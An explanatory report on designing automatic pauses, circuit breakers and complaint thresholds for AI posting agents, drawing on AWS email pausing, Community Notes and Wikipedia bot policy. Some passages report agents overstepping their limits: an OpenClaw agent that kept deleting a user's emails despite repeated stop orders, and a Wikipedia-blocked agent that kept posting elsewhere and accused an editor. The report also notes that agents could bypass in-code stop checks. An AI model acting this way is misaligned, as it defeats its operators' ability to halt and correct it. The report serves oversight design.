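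The effect of requiring agreement also depends on which decision requires it. X requires agreement from both sides to display a note, so one side may be able to hide a note by withdrawing its support, as the Telegram subscribers seem to have done. If an operator requires agreement to pause an agent, a hostile group can't stop the agent alone, but a loyal group can keep a harmful agent running by not objecting.

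The most direct defence is to check the post before pausing. A person or a second program compares the sausage notice with the product's label and price, and leaves the agent running if they match. This works against every cause in the table, including a fare rise that thousands of people sincerely hate. A person may take too long to check a post at night. A program is faster, but if it uses the same model or out-of-date price list as the agent, it may repeat the agent's mistake and approve the post.

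A checking program also has to be very good at recognising harmful posts. Suppose the supermarket uses a threshold of 12, which gives about 8 false alarms and 2 real ones a year when reports are independent. The checker clears 90% of the harmless posts but also 15% of the harmful ones. That leaves 0.8 false alarms and 1.7 real ones a year, so about 68% of pauses are justified, up from 20%.

With the checker, the supermarket avoids 7.2 needless pauses a year but misses 0.3 more incidents. An incident does 20 times as much harm as a needless pause, so the checker prevents 7.2 units of harm and adds 6, a net benefit of only 1.2. If it wrongly cleared 20% of harmful posts instead, the added harm would be 8 units and the supermarket would be better off without it. An account that attracts frequent campaigns would gain more from the same checker because it has more needless pauses to avoid. Alerting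 a person whenever the checker clears a post would also catch some of the missed incidents.

### Whether a crowd can silence an account

Even with these defences, an automatic pause gives readers some power to stop an account they dislike. American lawyers use the term "heckler's veto" for a similar problem, in which the authorities stop a speaker because the audience is hostile. Hostile readers can trigger an automatic pause without persuading any authority if they raise enough objections, and they can time it to do the most harm.

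Coordinated reports may affect more than the posts they target. If every notice a supermarket's AI agent posts about vegan food leads to a pause, staff may tell the agent to avoid the subject. The forum members who filed the reports then get what they wanted without filing any more, and the supermarket's records show fewer false alarms.

Defenders of the automatic pause can reply that a short, reviewable stop does limited damage. Earlier posts stay online, and the agent resumes once somebody has checked the disputed one. A half-hour pause takes up about 0.3% of a week-long offer. The operator's own pause also stops only the agent, so staff can keep posting by hand. The No Kings takedown was much more severe because it hid the whole account and kept its administrators from using it.

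This is a good reply for most commercial accounts, provided the crowd can't trigger the pause repeatedly. If the agent posts six times a day and the forum attacks every post, half-hour pauses add up to three hours of silence. Ignoring further reports about a post once a reviewer has approved it would help, but the forum could move on to the next post. After two needless pauses in a day, the supermarket could also switch to alerts without pauses. This works only if somebody is available to respond, because a harmful post later that day would stay up until they did.

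A right to review is of little use to an organisation that needs press coverage to get a review. Women Help Women, which shares information about safe abortion, lost its Instagram account over an alleged breach of Meta's rules on drugs and other restricted goods. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the organisation got the account back only after a public campaign and national news coverage. Around a quarter of the people and groups who contributed to an EFF campaign on the subject said they had lost a whole account or page. Contributors chose to come forward, so the figure can't be applied to everyone who posts about abortion, and there is no sign that coordinated reporting caused the removals.

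Restoring an account quickly is not enough when its posts are useful only for a short time. On 27 October 2026, a week before the election, Instagram suspended an account that Angie Nixon, a Senate candidate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters, while her campaign was holding a rally. She reported that the account was back an hour later, according to The New Republic's *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate’s Instagram Page?*, but by then live posts from the rally had presumably lost much of their value. International Business Times UK's *Meta Faces Election Interference Questions After Angie Nixon's Latino Instagram Is Suspended* reports that the notice cited account integrity rules, and that it was unclear what triggered the suspension or whether a person was involved.

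The Oversight Board argues that wrongly removing political speech before an election can irreversibly discourage participation. It was discussing removals by a platform, but a pause could do similar harm if an election office relied on an agent to announce that a polling station had moved. Reopening the account the next morning would not help people who had gone to the wrong place.

False alarms are more serious in emergencies. Suppose a county uses an AI agent to tell residents which roads to take to escape a flood, and they have 40 minutes to leave. A hostile group or a surge of frightened replies could trigger a half-hour pause, which would use up most of that time.

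Exempting the agent from pauses would be dangerous too, because it might be sending people towards a flooded bridge. Both mistakes could be deadly, and the number of complaints is poor evidence for choosing between them. It would be better for a person to check each route before the agent publishes it, and for a spike in complaints to alert that person immediately instead of stopping the agent.

Critics of Meta have made similar proposals for elections. A lawyer at EFF suggested human review of election content, or emergency channels for appealing automated restrictions. The No Kings Coalition asked Meta to guarantee human review within one hour of any automated action on midterm content. A reviewer meeting that deadline on 17 October could have restored the account by 2:30 PM. The account would have been visible only about half an hour sooner, but its administrators could have resumed posting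 about three hours sooner. According to UA.News, the coalition says Meta told it on 30 October that it had no plans to change the policy.

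## Audience complaints as a limit on senders: bulk email and Community Notes

Two large services already restrict automated senders according to how recipients react. Amazon's email service can stop a company's mail when too many people mark it as spam. X limits how many corrections an AI account can propose, based on how volunteers rated its earlier ones. Both publish their thresholds, so they are useful models for an AI posting agent, although neither covers agents that post directly to the public.

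### How Amazon counts complaints

Amazon Simple Email Service (SES), part of Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, sends newsletters, receipts and other bulk mail for companies. AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* defines a complaint as a recipient's report that they don't want an email. Typically, the recipient presses a "report spam" button and their email provider passes the complaint to AWS.

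Some providers don't pass complaints on, so AWS leaves their customers out of the calculation:

complaint rate = complaints / messages sent to providers that pass complaints to AWS

The choice of denominator can greatly change the complaint rate. Suppose a shop sends 2,000 messages, 800 of them to providers that pass complaints on, and receives one complaint. The rate is 0.125% if the shop divides by those 800 messages and 0.05% if it divides by all 2,000.

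AWS calculates a sender's complaint rate over a "representative volume" of mail rather than a fixed period such as a week. This volume reflects the sender's usual habits and differs between senders. A sender therefore can't reproduce its official rate exactly, though the published statistics give a good indication.

AWS places an account under review when its complaint rate reaches 0.1%. The sender can keep sending but has to fix the problem before the review ends. At 0.5%, AWS may pause the account. It can also pause an account without a review if the problem is very serious or keeps recurring. Complaints that people make directly to AWS don't count toward the rate, but they can lead to a review and eventually a pause.

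AWS customers share the internet addresses that send their mail, so one company's unwanted newsletters could make it harder for another company's receipts to reach an inbox. AWS's *Why is my Amazon SES sending account under review or paused?* explains that a pause can protect the reputation of those shared addresses.

### Pausing one stream or a whole account

A sender can also pause itself before AWS steps in. AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending for your entire Amazon SES account* describes the setup, which works as follows:

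1. SES sends the account's complaint rate to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service.
2. The sender creates a CloudWatch alarm with a threshold for that rate.
3. When the rate crosses the threshold, the alarm sends a message to a notification service.
4. The notification starts a short program, called a function, which switches the account's sending setting from true to false.

No person has to approve any of these steps. The notification can also go to staff by email or text message, which is worth setting up because the sample function only writes an error to a log if it fails to stop the mail. The function covers only one of Amazon's geographical regions, so a company that sends from two regions needs two copies, or mail from the other region may keep going out.

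The second version, in AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending for a configuration set*, stops only the messages that share a configuration set, which is a label the sender attaches to related messages. Each configuration set can have its own complaint rate, alarm and function. The launch announcement, AWS's *Protect your Reputation with Email Pausing and Configuration Set Reputation Metrics*, gives the example of separating marketing mail from transactional mail such as receipts.

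Separate streams make a fault easier to detect and limit the disruption. Suppose a company sends 90,000 receipts that draw no complaints and 10,000 advertisements that draw 50. The complaint rate for the whole account is 0.05%, which is below the review level, but the rate for advertisements alone is 0.5%. An alarm on the advertising stream would stop the advertisements and let the receipts continue.

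AWS recommends setting the alarm below its own review level, but its documentation gives two figures for that level. The figure is 0.1% in the guide for whole accounts and the FAQ, and 0.5% in the guide for configuration sets. The lower figure is safer, since an alarm set just under 0.5% might fire long after AWS had started a review.

The guides recommend testing the setup by briefly forcing the alarm on. The alarm returns to normal within seconds, but sending stays off because the function can only disable sending. Someone has to run a separate command to turn sending back on, for either the stream or the whole account. This takes moments and doesn't require permission from AWS.

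Lifting a pause that AWS imposed takes longer. The sender must reply to a support case and explain what caused the problem, what changes it has already made, and how they will prevent a recurrence. Promised changes don't count. AWS may ask further questions before deciding whether to lift the pause.

A pause doesn't lower the complaint rate by itself, because no new mail goes out to dilute the old complaints. A sender with 30 complaints from 20,000 messages has a rate of 0.15%. If the old mail stays in the calculation, the sender must send another 10,000 messages without a complaint to bring the rate down to 0.1%.

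These guides explain how the rules work but don't report how many senders AWS pauses or how many of those pauses are mistakes. They are good evidence that an audience-triggered pause is technically simple, but they don't show how well its thresholds separate good senders from bad ones.

### The same percentage for a small sender

A fixed percentage limit is much harsher on small senders. With 2,000 messages, two complaints reach 0.1% and ten reach 0.5%. The table shows how often a sender with an acceptable true complaint rate of 0.05% would reach the review level by chance, if complaints are independent and every message is counted.

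| Messages counted | Complaints that reach 0.1% | Complaints that reach 0.5% | Chance that the acceptable sender reaches 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 10 | 26% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 100 | 0.3% |
| 200,000 | 200 | 1,000 | Almost none |

About a quarter of such small batches would draw enough complaints to trigger a review even though nothing was wrong. The 0.5% level is far less likely to cause a false alarm, because the chance of ten complaints from 2,000 messages is about one in nine million.

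The representative volume probably reduces this problem, because AWS can look further back when a sender has little recent mail. This doesn't help a sender with no history. Looking further back also makes the rate slower to change, since months of good mail can outweigh one bad week.

### How Community Notes limits AI writers

Community Notes on X began accepting notes from AI accounts in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, describe the current rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Their account is therefore authoritative on the rules but is not an independent assessment of them.

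A new AI writer's 50 most recent notes must pass three automatic checks before any volunteer rates them. At least 95% must contain working links, and software must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. A language model also predicts whether readers will find the notes helpful, based on whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

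From then on, ratings determine how much the account can write. Each note has one of three statuses. It is helpful, in which case X shows it to everyone, or not helpful, or still undecided. X calculates the account's hit rate over the last 14 days:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that a writer doesn't lose its allowance because few people saw its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. X's developer documentation gives a smaller maximum of 250 submission requests a day, but it describes the system as a pilot and probably predates the current rule.

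Suppose an AI writer has 200 notes that count, of which 46 are helpful, 6 are not helpful and 148 are undecided. Its hit rate is (46 − 6)/200, or 20%, and it can write 500 notes a day. If raters then judge 20 of the undecided notes not helpful, its hit rate falls to (46 − 26)/200, or 10%, and its daily limit falls by 90%, to 50 notes.

The account would also lose access to all but the smallest of the lists X gives AI writers of posts that may need a note. The largest list has about 57 times as many posts as the smallest. To use anything beyond the smallest, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of its notes rated not helpful. The writer in the example now has 13% rated not helpful. The largest list also requires at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the last 90 days.

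An AI writer's permission to write notes can therefore shrink in stages. When X announced the scheme, it said AI writers could "gain and lose capabilities over time", according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*.

The 14-day average makes the basic formula slow to respond. If a writer with a 20% hit rate starts writing only bad notes, and raters immediately reject a fifth of them and leave the rest undecided, its hit rate takes three and a half days to fall to 10%. At the maximum allowance, the writer could submit 1,750 more notes in that time. X has a separate rule for sudden drops in quality, which presumably acts faster.

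Some of the response is quicker because the writer's own software handles it. The biggest AI writer, SpaceXAI's Community Writer, monitors the ratings on its notes as they arrive and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues present this mainly as a way to save volunteers' time, but it is also a working example of software withdrawing AI-written text because people rated it badly. The software withdraws notes one at a time and doesn't stop the writer from posting more.

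### How raters reach a verdict

Volunteers rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. A plain average would let the larger political side win every dispute. Community Notes instead estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. In simplified form:

predicted rating = rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

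Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, and none is unusually lenient. Eighty raters on the left call a note helpful (1) and twenty on the right call it unhelpful (0), so the plain average is 0.8. The formula fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Another eighty supporters on the left would raise the average but leave the helpfulness at 0.5. A note that both sides found helpful would have a helpfulness of 1.

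The real calculation also pulls every note's score towards zero, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to overcome this and appear.

The system also gives less influence to unreliable raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains that the system compares each person's ratings with the eventual verdicts, and leaves people out of a second round of scoring if their ratings match too few of them. It counts only ratings made before the verdict was known, because otherwise someone could build up a good record by agreeing with old decisions.

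The same document describes a stricter test for people who both write and rate notes. Their ratings count in the second round only if they have at least five helpful notes for every unhelpful one. An AI writer whose 100 notes included 30 helpful and 10 unhelpful ones would fail this test, but its hit rate of 20% would still earn it the maximum writing allowance.

Comparing a note's ratings with those from a random sample of raters gives some protection against organised groups. A Telegram channel can link its subscribers to a particular note to rate, but it can't control whom X picks for the sample. If the people who sought out a note rate it very differently from the sample, that may be a sign of a campaign.

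Finally, a small margin keeps a note from appearing and disappearing as each new rating arrives. Once a note is public, X hides it only if its score falls slightly below the level that made it public. For example, if notes appeared at 0.40 and disappeared below 0.39, a public note whose score moved between 0.395 and 0.405 would stay public.

### R Street's comparison of AI and human notes

The largest independent study of these AI writers comes from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, used X's public data on 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. He identified AI writers by a code in their enrolment records and found 24 active ones, which wrote 31,464 notes.

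| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a first verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The 6.0-hour figure covers only notes that received a verdict, and fewer than a quarter of the AI notes did. Of those that did, a tenth took about 45 hours or longer. The difference from human notes was too small to rule out chance.

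First verdicts also don't always last. Purnell measured the time to a first verdict for 7,423 AI notes, but only 6,391 had a verdict when he downloaded the data. About one in seven most likely lost its verdict as more ratings came in.

The comparison between AI and human writers has a more serious weakness, because the two groups wrote about different posts. X offered AI writers posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. AI writers had also passed the entry checks and were working under a limit that penalized bad notes. The 18.0% therefore reflects the whole system of selection and limits, and can't show that an AI model writes better notes than a person would about the same post.

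Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made that closer comparison with an AI writer they built. It wrote 1,614 notes over three months, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, the reverse of Purnell's result.

Timing explains at least part of this. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. They studied only one AI writer, but their results show how much a rating can depend on when people see something. By June 2026 the delay had shrunk for at least one writer. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer posted the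 first note on 60% of posts, excluding notes their authors deleted.

Purnell's data on why people rejected notes are probably more useful to the operator of a posting agent. Raters could give several reasons, and the most common one for AI notes was that the note wasn't needed, given in 50.6% of unhelpful ratings. Only 31.9% called the note incorrect. One AI writer missed that a post was a joke and wrote a note correctly identifying the origin of a meme character, which a fact-checking program would probably have approved.

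Purnell also found two AI accounts that did much worse than the average human. Of the notes that got a verdict, raters found only 31.6% of one account's helpful, and 46.2% of the other's. He recommends automatically suspending accounts that consistently underperform. X's formula already penalises accounts like these, because an account with more unhelpful notes than helpful ones has a negative hit rate. But the two accounts had written only 101 and 217 notes, and most notes never get a verdict, so a fair suspension rule would need a minimum number of verdicts.

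R Street uses the study to argue against European-style regulation of content moderation. It wants the US to keep Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post, and federal law to override some state rules on AI. It also supports more reliable funding for government statistics, which AI notes often cite.

The data don't settle these questions, because the study doesn't compare Community Notes with a regulated system. Its warning that state rules would burden the small operators behind the most productive AI writers also looks weak. The study acknowledges elsewhere that X hadn't disclosed who the operators were, and by June 2026 SpaceXAI's own writer was producing 52% of all the notes X showed to the public. The study's basic counts are more trustworthy than its policy conclusions, since anyone can recalculate the counts from X's data.

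### What carries over to AI posts

X shows a note to the public only after raters find it helpful, so a slow decision on a bad note does little harm. An ordinary post, however, is public before anyone can object. If the retailer's abusive agent had kept posting for the six hours that a typical decision on a note takes, its posts would have reached 240,000 views, compared with 30,000 under an automatic pause.

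An operator could also copy the delay by showing each draft to volunteers before publishing it. This would suit a weekly recipe much better than a bus notice, since a notice about the 7:00 bus would be useless if it appeared at 1 PM. Most drafts might also never be published, as happens with Community Notes.

Withholding notes isn't complete protection either, because volunteers have to see a note to rate it. A false note involving the news channel MSNBC reportedly spread as a screenshot before raters had approved it. Rejecting a note later doesn't remove screenshots that people have already shared.

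Bulk email is closer to ordinary posting in this respect, because the message has already arrived when the recipient complains. But a spam complaint is much better evidence of a fault, because AWS wants to stop unwanted mail and a complaint means that somebody didn't want it. A passenger's complaint about a fare rise doesn't show that the bus company's agent did anything wrong. AWS's 0.1% happens to equal the bus company's threshold for pausing its agent, 10 objections per 10,000 views, but this is no reason to think the figure suits both.

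Complaints can also fall without any improvement in the content. AWS tells senders to remove everyone who complains from their mailing lists, but warns that dozens of others may have disliked the same message without reporting it. Similarly, when the most annoyed readers on a social network block an agent, they stop seeing its posts and objecting to them, so the complaint rate drops. An operator should therefore check the posts before treating a lower rate as a recovery.

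Separate streams would also work well for AI posting. The supermarket could label special offers, answers to shoppers and safety recalls differently, and give each its own threshold. Many complaints about offers would then pause the offers but not the recall notices. However, each stream would receive fewer complaints, so its complaint rate would be less reliable.

X's sliding allowance is also worth copying because it can slow a sender without stopping it completely. The supermarket sends an alert at 12 reports an hour and pauses the agent at 14. At 12, it could also limit the agent to one post an hour until someone has read the alert. The agent would then publish fewer bad posts while staff investigated, and shoppers would lose little if the alarm was false.

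The Community Notes hit rate is harder to copy because it depends on raters who judge notes helpful or unhelpful, and most social networks offer only likes. If an agent's posting allowance grew with its likes, the agent would have the same incentive to flatter its readers that thumbs-up ratings gave GPT-4o.

Community Notes' practice of pulling scores towards zero suggests a way to treat small accounts more fairly. An operator could add some imaginary ordinary messages to every account before calculating its rate. With 10,000 extra messages and 5 extra complaints, the formula is:

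adjusted rate = (complaints + 5) / (messages + 10,000)

Two complaints from 2,000 messages now give a rate of 7/12,000, or 0.06%, instead of 0.1%. Ten complaints give 0.125%, which would still justify a review but not a pause. The rate for a large account hardly changes. With 300 complaints from 200,000 messages, it falls from 0.15% to 0.145%.

After the adjustment, the small account needs seven complaints to reach 0.1%, so it would almost never get there by chance. A small sender with a true complaint rate of 0.2%, twice the review level, would reach seven complaints only 11% of the time, compared with 91% for the original two. The adjustment protects good small accounts mainly by waiting for more complaints, which also gives bad accounts longer to operate.

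## What a pause stops and how posting resumes

Stopping an agent completely is one of several possible responses to a spike. The table lists six, from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff only | A false alarm wastes only a few minutes | Bad posts continue until somebody reads the alert |
| Slow the agent down | Fewer bad posts go out during the investigation | Some still go out, and urgent answers arrive late |
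| Hold drafts for approval | Good posts can still go out | Somebody has to read every draft |
| Stop one topic or type of post | The rest of the account keeps working | It does little if the fault affects every topic |
| Stop all posting | The agent can't publish anything else harmful | Its useful posts and corrections stop too |
| Hide or delete published posts | Fewer people see the harmful content | Readers lose the replies that corrected it, and deletion may be permanent |

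Checking held drafts can take a lot of staff time. If the bus company's agent writes 300 replies a day and each takes a minute to check, that is five hours of work a day. BrandBastion's *How to Customize AI Safeguards [coming soon]* describes a planned feature that reduces the work by holding only the drafts that break a rule, such as those that promise a refund or give medical advice. Customers could also archive these drafts without reading them. This would save more time, but staff wouldn't find out when a rule blocks good replies.

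Stopping one type of post works best when the fault has a narrow cause. If the supermarket's agent misreads allergen labels, the supermarket can stop the agent's answers about ingredients but let it keep posting opening hours. After a faulty model update, stopping all posts would be safer.

None of the first five responses affects posts that are already public. In the bus company example, the wrong timetable would keep misleading passengers after the pause at 7:50. Staff should save a copy of the post and its replies, then hide the post and publish a correction themselves. Hiding is usually better than deleting because staff can undo it.

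Letting the program hide posts automatically would be risky. A hostile forum can delay the supermarket's next notice about vegan sausages by triggering a pause. With automatic hiding, it could also remove the accurate notice already posted.

### Where to enforce the stop

A stop is least reliable when it is placed in the agent's written instructions, because the language model can ignore or lose them. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits, and the instruction to wait was lost.

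Yue typed three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 PM, but the agent continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The same setup had worked well on a small test inbox, so a short test of a stop instruction may not reveal this problem.

This is one user's experience with email rather than public posts, but OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training reduced this problem in the long-running model that OpenAI had paused.

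A check in the agent's own code is stronger because it runs whether or not the model applies the rule. Siddique's karma check works this way. But some agents can run commands and edit files on their own computer, so they might change or bypass the check.

A separate publishing service avoids this weakness. The agent sends each draft to the service, which holds the account's access token, the credential that lets software post. During a pause, the service stops publishing, and the agent can post only if it has another way to do so, such as a browser already logged in to the account.

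The operator can also revoke the access token, so that the platform rejects the agent's posts. This works even if the publishing service is faulty, but it is slower to reverse because a person must approve the new connection in a browser (Ramonov, 2026, *AI Agent Social Media Guardrails for Unattended Posting*). Ramonov founded Blotato, which sells a publishing service, but this requirement comes from a widely used login standard.

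Revoking a token may also prevent the operator's software from reading new complaints or hiding old posts. If the platform allows it, the operator should keep separate tokens for reading and posting. An automatic pause is probably best implemented in the publishing service, with token revocation as a backup.

Both methods work only on the accounts they cover. The agent that Wikipedia blocked in March 2026 kept publishing elsewhere. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent complained that it could no longer reply on its talk page. An operator whose agent posts on four networks needs a stop that covers all four.

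### Scheduled posts, retries and posts in progress

Publishing tools for human marketing teams often have a pause button, but many stop only scheduled posts. Even these buttons are fairly recent. According to MarTech's *Most Social Media Management Tools Still Lack “Emergency Stop” Button*, users of the scheduling tool Buffer had to stop each social account separately in November 2015.

The Pause All button in Sprout Social, another publishing tool, moves scheduled messages to drafts but doesn't affect replies or posts that users publish immediately. An agent that replies to people in real time would therefore keep replying. Similarly, Grok seems to have kept producing images after xAI switched off its text replies. According to Zoho's *Pause and resume posts*, team members can still publish new posts during a pause, so an agent with a team member's permissions presumably could too.

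Social News Desk's *Pause All Scheduled and Automated Posts for Emergencies or Breaking News* describes a broader stop for newsrooms and government agencies. Posts due during the pause fail, and someone has to reschedule or delete them. But the automated feed starts again as soon as an administrator lifts the pause, which is convenient after breaking news but risky if the feed caused the pause.

An operator shouldn't publish the whole backlog when the pause ends. A notice about the 7:00 bus is useless at noon, and the fault that caused the pause may have affected the waiting drafts too. CoSchedule's *Pause all scheduled social messages* requires users to reschedule each missed message they still want to publish. This is tedious, but it means someone has to look at each message before it goes out.

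An agent may also be partway through writing a post when the pause begins. If the bus agent checks for a pause at 7:49 and spends two minutes writing a reply, the reply goes out after the pause begins at 7:50. Siddique's program has this gap because it checks only before the model starts writing. A second check immediately before sending would close it.

Ramonov explains that a publishing service typically returns a receipt when it accepts a post and publishes the post later. Some posts the agent has sent may therefore still be unpublished when a pause begins. The program should then look up every recent receipt, cancel any posts that haven't gone out, and tell staff about those it was too late to cancel.

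Retries can also publish the same post twice. If the connection fails while the agent is sending a post, the post may have gone out even though no confirmation came back. Ramonov recommends giving each intended post a fixed key based on its text and account. Before any retry, the program looks up the key and checks what happened to the earlier attempt.

A retry loop can also treat a pause as a temporary fault and keep trying, so the post goes out as soon as the pause ends. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* advises stopping retries when the breaker indicates that the fault isn't temporary. The publishing service should return a distinct "paused" response, and the posting agent should then save the draft and stop trying.

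### Several agents on one account

Suppose the supermarket has five agents posting from one account, and each keeps its own record of whether posting is paused. If only one receives the order to pause, the other four will keep posting. The agents need a single shared record, which the publishing service checks before every post. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* keeps this record in a database table that administrators can edit to force a stop or a restart.

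A shared pause can also be too broad. Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several independent parts of a system, because a fault in one then blocks the others. The supermarket could keep a separate record for each agent, plus one for the whole account. The publishing service would log which agent wrote each post, so complaints about recipes would pause only the recipe agent, while a rise in complaints across all five agents would pause the whole account.

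### When the monitoring data stops

If a broken connection keeps complaints from reaching the monitor, the missing data can be mistaken for a lack of complaints. AWS lets users choose whether an alarm treats missing data as bad, treats it as normal, stays in its current state, or switches to "insufficient data", which is the default. An automatic pause that runs only when the alarm goes off would not run in the "insufficient data" state.

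AWS suggests treating missing data as bad when a measure usually produces data all the time, and as normal when it produces data only after an error. Complaints are the second kind of measure, so missing complaint data would count as normal, and a broken connection would leave the agent running with no protection.

The operator can avoid this by having the monitor report at regular intervals even when there are no complaints. For example, the bus company's monitor could send a complaint count every five minutes. If three counts in a row failed to arrive, the publishing service would hold new drafts and alert staff. This would cause some needless pauses when the monitor broke down, so an operator with nobody on duty at night might prefer to slow the agent instead.

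Ramonov also recommends an alert when an agent has not posted for longer than usual. A forgotten pause or an expired token produces no error and no complaints, and may go unnoticed for days.

### The circuit breaker step by step

A circuit breaker keeps track of whether posting is allowed and when to test it again. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea. The breaker was designed for programs that depend on other services, such as a shop's website that calls a payment system. After several failed calls, it blocks further calls so the website doesn't waste time waiting for a system that is down.

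The breaker has three states. Their names come from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit:

- **Closed:** posts go out normally.
- **Open:** no posts go out.
- **Half-open:** a few trial posts go out to test whether the problem has gone.

This pseudocode applies the idea to the bus company's agent. The usual rate is 2 objections per 10,000 views, and the pause level is 10.

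```
state = CLOSED

every minute:
    if state is CLOSED and objections per 10,000 views >= 10:
        state = OPEN
        cancel scheduled posts and alert staff

    if state is OPEN and a person has approved a restart:
        state = HALF_OPEN
        use up the approval
        start the trial counts at zero

    if state is HALF_OPEN:
        if trial objections >= 5:
            state = OPEN
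            alert staff
        else if trial views >= 10,000:
            state = CLOSED
            count only posts sent since the restart

before sending any post:
    if state is OPEN or the data is over 15 minutes old:
        save as draft
    else if state is HALF_OPEN and a trial post
            went out in the last hour:
        save as draft
    else:
        send
```

Posting resumes only if the trial posts draw fewer than 5 objections in 10,000 views, which is half the pause level. If both levels were 10, an agent whose rate hovered around 10 would keep stopping and starting. *Introducing recovery thresholds for metric alerts* (Windzberg, 2017) describes the same problem in alerts about slow servers, which the monitoring company Datadog solves the same way. Elastic's *Recovery condition settings for Kibana Universal Alerting* describes an option to turn off automatic recovery,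 so that an alert stays open until a person closes it.

The bus company's breaker requires a person's approval before posting resumes, where ordinary software uses a timer. A payment system often recovers without help, so it makes sense to try it again after a minute. But an agent with a wrong timetable will still have it an hour later. Complaints will probably fall during the pause because the agent isn't publishing anything new to complain about, so fewer complaints don't show that the fault is fixed.

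The trial also takes longer than in ordinary software. A call to a payment system succeeds or fails within seconds, but a post takes time to reach readers. If objections are independent, an agent that has returned to its usual rate of 2 objections per 10,000 will fail the trial about 5% of the time, and one still drawing 15 per 10,000 will pass less than 0.1% of the time.

A shorter trial would be much less reliable. If it lasted only 1,000 views and a single objection counted as failure, the faulty agent would pass 22% of the time and the healthy one would fail 18% of the time. The trial must also require a minimum number of views rather than posts, because an agent whose posts nobody saw could pass without drawing any complaints. Ramonov describes a case in which TikTok restricts posts from unapproved software to the account's owner, even though the publishing service reports them as published.

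When several agents share an account, the publishing service has to reserve the hourly trial slot before it sends a post. Otherwise, five agents could all see the slot as free and send five trial posts at once.

Fowler recommends logging every change in the breaker's state and letting staff trip or reset it by hand. A posting agent needs a manual stop because some serious mistakes, such as the bus agent's wrong answer about step-free access, draw few complaints.

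### A developer's karma rules

Siddique published a version with three modes, based on the agent's karma on Moltbook. An agent with more than 5 karma can start new threads. If its karma is above 0 but no higher than 5, it can only reply, and if it is below 0, it can only read. The source is a developer's personal account of one agent, and nobody has evaluated the design.

The published code doesn't match this description. It makes the agent read-only if its karma is below 0 and still falling. Otherwise, it lets the agent post freely if its posts average at least one comment each, and limits it to replies if they average fewer. An agent at −16 whose karma had just started to rise could therefore start new threads. The code also counts hostile comments, so a post that attracted twenty angry replies would help the agent qualify to post freely.

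An agent in the read-only mode described in the post has almost no way to earn votes, because it can't write anything, so it could stay below 0 indefinitely. Siddique avoided this by letting the agent post replies while it recovered. The ban on promotion was in the model's instructions, so the agent could have forgotten it.

The agent's karma rose by 6 points in four days of replies. At that pace, it would have needed about another week to reach 0. It isn't clear how much the restriction helped, because there was no similar agent without it for comparison.

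Karma also reacts slowly because it is a running total. An agent with 500 points could lose 400 of them in a day and still be allowed to post. Moving between modes is a useful idea, but an operator would do better to base the modes on recent complaints per view.

### Wikipedia's rules for stopping bots

Wikipedia has dealt with faulty bots for much longer. Under its bot policy, editors should report minor problems to the operator. If a bot is causing serious trouble, they should first try the stop button that many bots have on their user pages, or disable only the faulty task, and then talk to the operator. If there is no button or the problem is urgent, they can ask an administrator to block the account.

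This order puts the narrowest and most easily reversed stop first and keeps a block as a backup that doesn't depend on the bot's code. The policy also suggests restricting who can edit a bot's control page, to prevent abuse. The rule is stricter for bots with administrator powers, which operators must shut down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour.

Under another rule, operators shouldn't use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot. This rule would make sense for AI agents too. The agent that Wikipedia blocked in 2026 used its talk page to accuse an editor of incivility and harassment, which gave the volunteers more work. During a pause, a person should answer complaints.

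New bots normally have a short, supervised trial before approval. In a 2008 discussion on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, *Bot policy/Archive 23*, an editor complained that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours and suggested limiting new bots to perhaps five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits. Another editor replied that trials were typically limited to 50 or 100 edits in total.

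The limit on the total is much safer, because at five edits a minute the faulty bot could still have made 600 edits in those two hours. An operator restarting an AI agent could combine the two limits, for example by allowing one post an hour and pausing the agent after ten posts until somebody has read them.

### What to know before resuming

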